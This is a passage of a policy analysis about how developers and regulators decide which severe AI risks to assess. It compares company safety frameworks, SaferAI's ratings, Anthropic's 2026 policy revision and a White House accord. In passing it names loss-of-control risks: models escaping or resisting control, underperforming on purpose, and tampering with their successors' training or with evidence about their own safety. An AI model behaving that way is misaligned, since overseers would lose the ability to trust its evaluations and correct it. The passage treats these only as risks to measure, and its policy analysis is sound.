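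These experiments covered only hacking exercises, and the researchers relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect why the models acted as they did. These limits matter more when a developer is claiming that a model is safe than when it is looking for danger. A test can show that a model will sometimes attack, but not how a model that behaved well would act under other conditions.

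### Three cases

The following cases are hypothetical. Under the EU Code, even a successful argument would only shorten the entry for a specified risk, but under a rule that allows exclusions the results would be these:

| System | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model trained without dangerous biology | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Small general model, well below one that passed a full assessment | Exclude for up to a year | Exclude for up to six months | Exclude escape by the model for up to six months |
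| Image-only generator | Exclude until its design changes | Exclude until its design changes | Exclude until its design changes |

The periods are judgements, not results from any study. They apply only while the developer controls the model and can reverse its decision.

Suppose a developer has removed virology from a frontier model's main training data, and the model does badly on a test of dangerous biology. The model can still search the web, read long papers and reason about them. A model with 6.9 billion parameters could use biology that researchers supplied, so the developer should expect a far more capable one to do it better. The filter also does not address chemical weapons. The model's programming skill alone is enough reason to keep cyberattacks on the list, and its ability to carry out long tasks is enough reason to keep loss of control.

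None of these exclusions is valid, even temporarily. The filter may still help keep the risk within the developer's tolerance, especially if the developer keeps the weights private and limits who can fine-tune the model.

**A small general model** is the most promising case for an ordinary exclusion, but being "well below an assessed model" helps only if the assessed model itself fell short of the dangerous level. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) warns that a model without frontier capabilities can still pose a risk. He recommends testing in tiers and reserving expensive evaluations for models that reach a set level of capability or that developers intend for high-risk fields.

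For this model, the developer might start with inexpensive tests of laboratory troubleshooting, exploit writing and long autonomous tasks. It should repeat them after fine-tuning the model and giving it the best available tools. If the small model scores far below the assessed model each time and has had no specialised training in biology or hacking, the exclusions are reasonable.

The cyber exclusion should be among the first to expire. Moonshot raised the same underlying model's score on its hacking test from 33.3% to 81% within months, mainly through further training, even though it was trying to hold the score down. Few outsiders could afford training on that scale, but the developer might. Six months is also roughly how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The exclusion for biological weapons can last somewhat longer, because an attacker still needs materials and laboratory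 skill, but the developer should reconsider it immediately after any extra training in biology.

The loss-of-control exclusion covers only the risk that a model escapes or resists control by its own actions, because passive loss of control depends more on people's choices than on the model's skill.

An expiry date is of little use if the developer publishes the weights. In that case, it is usually wiser to keep the cyberattack category, because later training has made such a large difference there.

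**An image-only generator** turns a written description into a picture. It can't run programs, use tools or continue a task after producing the image. This evidence comes mostly from the system's design. It is more durable than a low test score because a better prompt may bring out hidden knowledge but can't give the system a way to log in to a server.

The developer still has to check what the pictures can contain. Many image generators can draw legible text, and some use a language model to plan the image. If one can produce an accurate laboratory protocol as a poster, the developer should test it as a text system. A few hundred requests for diagrams, code and instructions, with specialists checking the results, would be a reasonable start. Even if 300 requests all failed, the true success rate could be as high as 1%, but for a system with no language model behind it, most of the reassurance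 comes from the design.

These exclusions could last for years if nothing changes, but they should end as soon as the developer connects the generator to a capable language model, lets it act through tools or trains it to produce technical documents. Even without those changes, the generator could help a criminal make a fake identity card for a break-in, but that falls well short of a large-scale, sophisticated cyberattack.

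The same developer would still have to set a tolerance for harmful manipulation wherever a list of severe risks includes it. An image generator can make a fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe without being able to reason, plan or write. Goemans and colleagues noted in 2024 that people were already using AI-generated media to fabricate political stories.

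## How does common practice among developers shape the list?

Companies began listing severe AI risks before any government required them to. METR proposed published safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic released the first one that September. Governments have since based commitments and laws on these documents, so a category that a few companies chose for themselves can become one that every company has to cover. Companies also keep revising their lists and can drop a category with little notice.

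### What the frameworks cover now

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Several companies have since replaced theirs. The table uses METR's comparison for Microsoft and Amazon and later documents for most of the others. These later documents include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026.

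| Developer and version | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control and AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological | No threshold | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Chemical and biological | Yes | AI self-improvement | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | CBRN | Yes | Loss of control, including self-improvement | Listed, without tiers |
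| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN | Yes | Misalignment; AI research | Exploratory level |
| Meta, version 2, 2026 | Chemical and biological | Yes | Loss of control | No |
| xAI, June 2026 | CBRN | Yes | Loss of control | Yes |
| Microsoft, as of December 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | No |
| Amazon, as of December 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Automated AI research | No |
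| Shanghai AI Lab, 2025 | Chemical and biological | Yes | Uncontrolled AI research; deception; self-replication | Yes |

Every developer in the table covers chemical and biological weapons, and only Anthropic's policy lacks a cyber threshold. The entries on loss of control differ more than they seem to. Amazon's covers only AI that automates AI research, while Anthropic's includes models that could tamper with their successors' training or with evidence about their own safety.

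Shanghai AI Lab is a research institute, so its list may not reflect what China's commercial developers do. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a framework when SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, compiled *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI hadn't published one either, although all three had signed the Seoul commitments.

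What counts as common practice depends partly on which companies you include. Of the 12 frameworks that METR compared, 11 covered biological weapons and 11 covered cyberattacks in some form, but only Google's and NVIDIA's covered manipulation. Only NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere listed discrimination. Cohere also listed malware, child sexual exploitation and insecure code, which are harms that a business using its models might encounter. Its framework is unusual compared with Google's or OpenAI's, but would look fairly normal among those of companies that sell software to banks.

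Some developers added risks to their lists during 2026. METR found only cyber, chemical and biological risks in Meta's 2025 framework, but Meta has since added loss of control. xAI added manipulation, and OpenAI listed it in the document it wrote to meet its legal duties. Both companies had signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, which requires signatories to assess manipulation. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and its list still doesn't include manipulation. This pattern suggests that the Code did more than other companies' example to get manipulation onto these lists, though three companies are too few to prove it.

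### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

SaferAI finished its assessments before February 2026, so its scores predate the 2026 versions in the table. It graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0% to 100%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, responds to them and governs the process. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%.

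One of SaferAI's criteria measures how well a company covers the risks that researchers already know about. OpenAI scored highest with 63%, followed by Google DeepMind with 43%. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four areas SaferAI looked for: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research. OpenAI scored higher because it divided the risks from autonomous AI more finely, for instance by separating models that copy themselves from models that underperform on purpose. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a longer list of risk areas.

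Companies did much worse at explaining what they had left out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% on this. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but didn't explain in their frameworks why the risks they excluded failed to meet them. Cohere said it rejected radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication because studies of these dangers were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This criticizes the research without addressing whether Cohere's models could cause the harm, and a developer could use the same reason to leave out almost any new risk.

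SaferAI scored every company it rated below 25% on defining risk tolerances in terms that outsiders could check. A score of 25% means that a company has partly addressed a criterion and given few details. Most companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them.

The scores for finding new categories were lower still. Nine companies got 0% for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three got at most 10%. SaferAI's researchers point out that this gap hasn't always existed. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI described its list as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a dedicated team effort to identify and add new categories, but it later dropped that promise. Meta did better on a related criterion about what happens after release, because it said it might add "entirely new risk domains" to its assessments. But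 its process for doing so started rather late, only once a model could carry out a harmful scenario from beginning to end.

These percentages rate companies' documents rather than their safety, so a company with careful internal practices but a short public framework would score badly, while one that wrote excellent promises and ignored them would score well. The researchers cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share its evaluation results. They didn't judge whether companies had set their thresholds at sensible levels. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. The ratings differ because AI Lab Watch also considered things such as published safety research.

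The benchmark is also demanding. SaferAI took its criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this study, and it describes that framework as a goal rather than something companies can already meet. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third. None of this accounts for the weak scores on exclusions, since a company can write a paragraph on why it left out a risk without any new science.

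### From one company's policy to everyone's duty

At first, only the company decides what goes on its list. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy, and an internal group at OpenAI approves the analysis behind each category it tracks. Outsiders can persuade these people, as METR did when it first proposed frameworks, but they can't add or remove a category themselves.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024 publicly promised to have a framework, but each could choose which risks to cover, so there was no required category to remove. A company could still avoid choosing any risks by not publishing a framework. METR counted 20 signatories and 12 frameworks by December 2025, and SaferAI identified Mistral AI and five other signatories that hadn't published theirs.

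The Frontier Model Forum's statement of June 2025 made similar choices by separate companies look like an industry position. A category could become part of that position if enough of the Forum's six members adopted it in their own frameworks. One member could weaken the consensus by dropping a category but couldn't easily remove it for the rest. Companies outside the Forum had no such influence. If the Forum had also counted NVIDIA and Cohere, two of eight companies would have included discrimination, rather than none of six.

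In the EU, the Code's independent chairs and the European Commission had the power to change the list. They took international approaches into account, and three of their four specified risks closely match the Forum's. The fourth, manipulation, shows that they weren't simply copying companies, because OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, three months before the Commission published the Code that made manipulation compulsory. Signatories can add risks to the four but can't remove any.

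The Code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, so companies still influence how signatories apply it. If one developer finds a better way to test for loss of control, the AI Office has a reason to expect similar work from the others. This affects how thoroughly a company must look for a risk on the list, but it doesn't add risks to the list.

Legislators in California and New York chose which types of catastrophe count, but each company sets the thresholds at which a model could pose a risk of one. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its own framework and publish it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although SaferAI's researchers note that it remains unclear what legally counts as a violation. For the smallest company covered, with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine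 per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Making companies keep their own promises encourages them to make vague ones. A precise promise is easier to break, so a cautious lawyer will prefer "we may consider pausing" to "we will pause". SB 53 reduces this incentive a little by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. The company can still weaken its framework, but it has to do so publicly.

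Some companies now keep their voluntary safety policy separate from the document they use to comply with the law. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, and the company says that its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't use any particular legal definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI has made a similar split. This lets a company change its voluntary list of risks without changing its legal one. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but the company must still cover the cyberattacks that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The voluntary document may be the better one, though. SaferAI graded Anthropic's older policy instead of the compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive.

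### What companies could gain by copying each other

SaferAI calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had already committed to on every criterion. The answer was 54%, three times the median:

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score from copying the best peer on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
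| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks, including tolerances | 17% | 39% |

When a company calls a commitment impractical, a useful reply is that a competitor has already made it. Some of the best examples come from companies that few people would look to for guidance. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. For example, G42 was the only company with a dedicated committee of managers to oversee risk, and Amazon described its protections against theft in the most detail. One unflattering explanation is that a company with weaker models can promise more because it doesn't expect to have to act on its promises soon.

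In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how good practice might spread without a law. He says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, although staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

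Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but it is consistent with the spread of frameworks from one company in 2023 to 12 in 2025. The account probably explains visible practices better than entries on a list. A job candidate may well care whether a company lets outside evaluators into its offices, but is less likely to reject an offer over how the company defines a cyber threshold.

Companies also can't copy a practice that none of them has. Even the best company had almost nothing on unknown risks that others could copy, and no company had a tolerance that outsiders could properly check. Copying could raise the governance score so much because banks and nuclear operators developed risk committees and audits long ago, and AI companies only have to adopt them. For tolerances, AI companies may still have to invent the method. A regulator that required today's best practice would get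 better committees fairly quickly, but not the tolerances those committees are supposed to enforce.

### When the standard is somebody else's model

A company can also lower its standards by measuring itself against its competitors. Meta's 2025 framework placed a model above its highest threshold only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once a rival's model could enable the same scenario, Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable it. The category would stay on the list and the framework's wording would stay the same, but it would be much harder for any new model to cross the threshold.

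SaferAI's researchers found related provisions in Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's policies. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added a provision, absent from version 2.0, that let the company consider how much risk a model added relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already reached the same capabilities, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

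The Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. That is true, and a careful company that loses its customers may not make anyone safer. But if each company judges what is normal by looking at the others, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

This matters for a required list because regulators often judge what is reasonable by industry practice. Regulators who looked only at persuasion in mid-2025 would have found that OpenAI had just stopped tracking it, and might have concluded that developers no longer considered it severe.

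### Changes without reasons

xAI and Google DeepMind both updated their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them, which allowed the researchers to compare versions. In February 2025, xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. xAI's February draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version. In the meantime it had released Grok 4, whose scores on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

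Google DeepMind made its thresholds less precise. In version 2.0, it gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a model substantially accelerating AI research. In version 3.0, it referred only to "historical rates". It also merged two cyber thresholds into one and stopped naming the internal councils that would review its decisions, referring instead to an appropriate part of the company.

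Neither company clearly explained these changes. They may have had good reasons. Google DeepMind might have found that progress was too hard to measure for a factor of two to mean much, and a company can improve its internal practices while simplifying its public documents. But without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company made a change because it learned something or because it expected to miss its own target.

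### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's latest rewrite is harder to judge because the company did explain it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised that, whatever its competitors did, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 ended that promise in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to doing the latter on its own.

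Anthropic argues that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one company paused to build better safeguards while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is strongest for a lone company with a small share of the risk. It is weaker for a leading developer, whose most capable model may be the main source of a new danger for several months. Anthropic also gave up the promise before anyone had tested it, so there is no evidence about whether its competitors would have followed, ignored or exploited a pause.

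Anthropic has replaced the promise with some commitments that depend on its competitors. It will aim to stay in line with its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Such commitments can work, but they can also leave every company waiting for the others. If five companies each promise to act once the other four do, they all keep their promises whether all five act or none do. A common legal requirement would settle which happens. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough.

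The rewrite changed the list as well as the promise. Besides cyberattacks, the current version leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, which the 2025 policy covered. It adds a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and extends the one for automated research, in principle, to fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, although Anthropic so far tests only for AI research.

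Anthropic (2026) presents the new version as the result of more than two years of learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. This explanation should be taken seriously, because the first frameworks were guesses about models that didn't exist yet, and some were bound to be wrong. A rigid commitment can also distort the assessment it depends on. If crossing a threshold would force a company to stop work worth billions of dollars, its testers will be under pressure to find that the model hasn't crossed it.

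Some evidence suggests that Anthropic doesn't revise its thresholds only to avoid meeting them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons among the changes since its previous report. In November, the company announced that it had met the updated AI research threshold. Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies of its 2026 revisions that show which words changed.

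Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between late February and early July 2026. Revisions this frequent are a separate problem, because even a reader with marked-up copies would have trouble tracking what the company had promised at the time of a particular release.

Learning from experience is a good reason to change a misleading test or a threshold set in the wrong place. A company is much less likely to learn that cyberattacks aren't a severe risk, and Anthropic has never claimed to have learned that. SaferAI's researchers suggest judging revisions by the framework's purpose. Frequent revision is healthy if the framework helps a company work out its own methods, but if regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to it, every revision makes that harder, even when the company explains itself well.

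An explanation also doesn't stop other developers from copying a decision. In SaferAI's study, a company could reach 54% by copying its peers. Anthropic had the highest overall score, so part of that 54% came from a policy it has since replaced. A competitor that wants to drop its promise to pause can now point out that the developer with the best-rated framework did the same.

### What is due next

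In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord contained four commitments but no dates. At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical safety controls by the end of the year. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

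The commitment that matters most for a shared list is also due on 31 January. By then, the companies must have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. "Minimum" suggests a common floor, but "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards. If so, the accord will produce six sets of standards that may not cover the same risks.

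The White House statement says the controls should monitor the alignment of models in critical areas, so that models don't gain access to computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is part of what other lists call loss of control. The companies' plans will also address cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. That would bring the accord close to the three categories that nearly every list shares, though nobody has announced that it will cover manipulation.

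The accord is voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Microsoft and Amazon haven't signed the accord. For now, the companies and the task force could add a category by agreement, and any company could leave one out without breaking a law.

The administration is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, the standards that companies write this winter could become the starting point for a binding rule. This gives companies a reason to take the standards seriously, but also to write down only what they already do. A regulator could guard against this by comparing the six sets of standards and requiring the broadest coverage among them, rather than only what all six share.

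A federal law could set the list directly. Amodei proposes that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to slow frontier AI development. Anthropic has already brought in such evaluators voluntarily, and the White House accord encourages similar steps, so this practice may become a requirement. The proposed limit on the speed of self-improvement would treat automated AI research as a danger to restrict across the whole industry, which no company's framework can do.

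But a duty to assess risks is only as broad as the risks the law names. If Congress required assessments and left the choice of categories to developers, it would repeat the gap in the Seoul commitments. If it wrote a detailed list into the law, it would need a faster way to update the list than passing another law. California's SB 53 has a similar problem. Starting in January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so adding manipulation would take a new act of the legislature.

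The EU has more ways to update its list. Under the AI Act, the AI Office is meant to encourage reviews of the Code, particularly as technical standards emerge. Developers may rely on the Code only until a European standard replaces it. Industry experts are among the members of the committees that write such standards, so companies will have another chance to shape the categories.

The Commission's enforcement powers, in effect since August 2026, could also change what the existing categories require in practice. If the AI Office accepts OpenAI's decision to set no tiers for manipulation, other signatories will have little reason to do more, and companies could end up addressing the risk in only a paragraph. If the office insists on tiers, the category will impose a substantive requirement without any change to the Code's wording. The office can also raise new risks without changing the Code,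 because signatories must already consider the information it sends them when they look for risks beyond the specified four.
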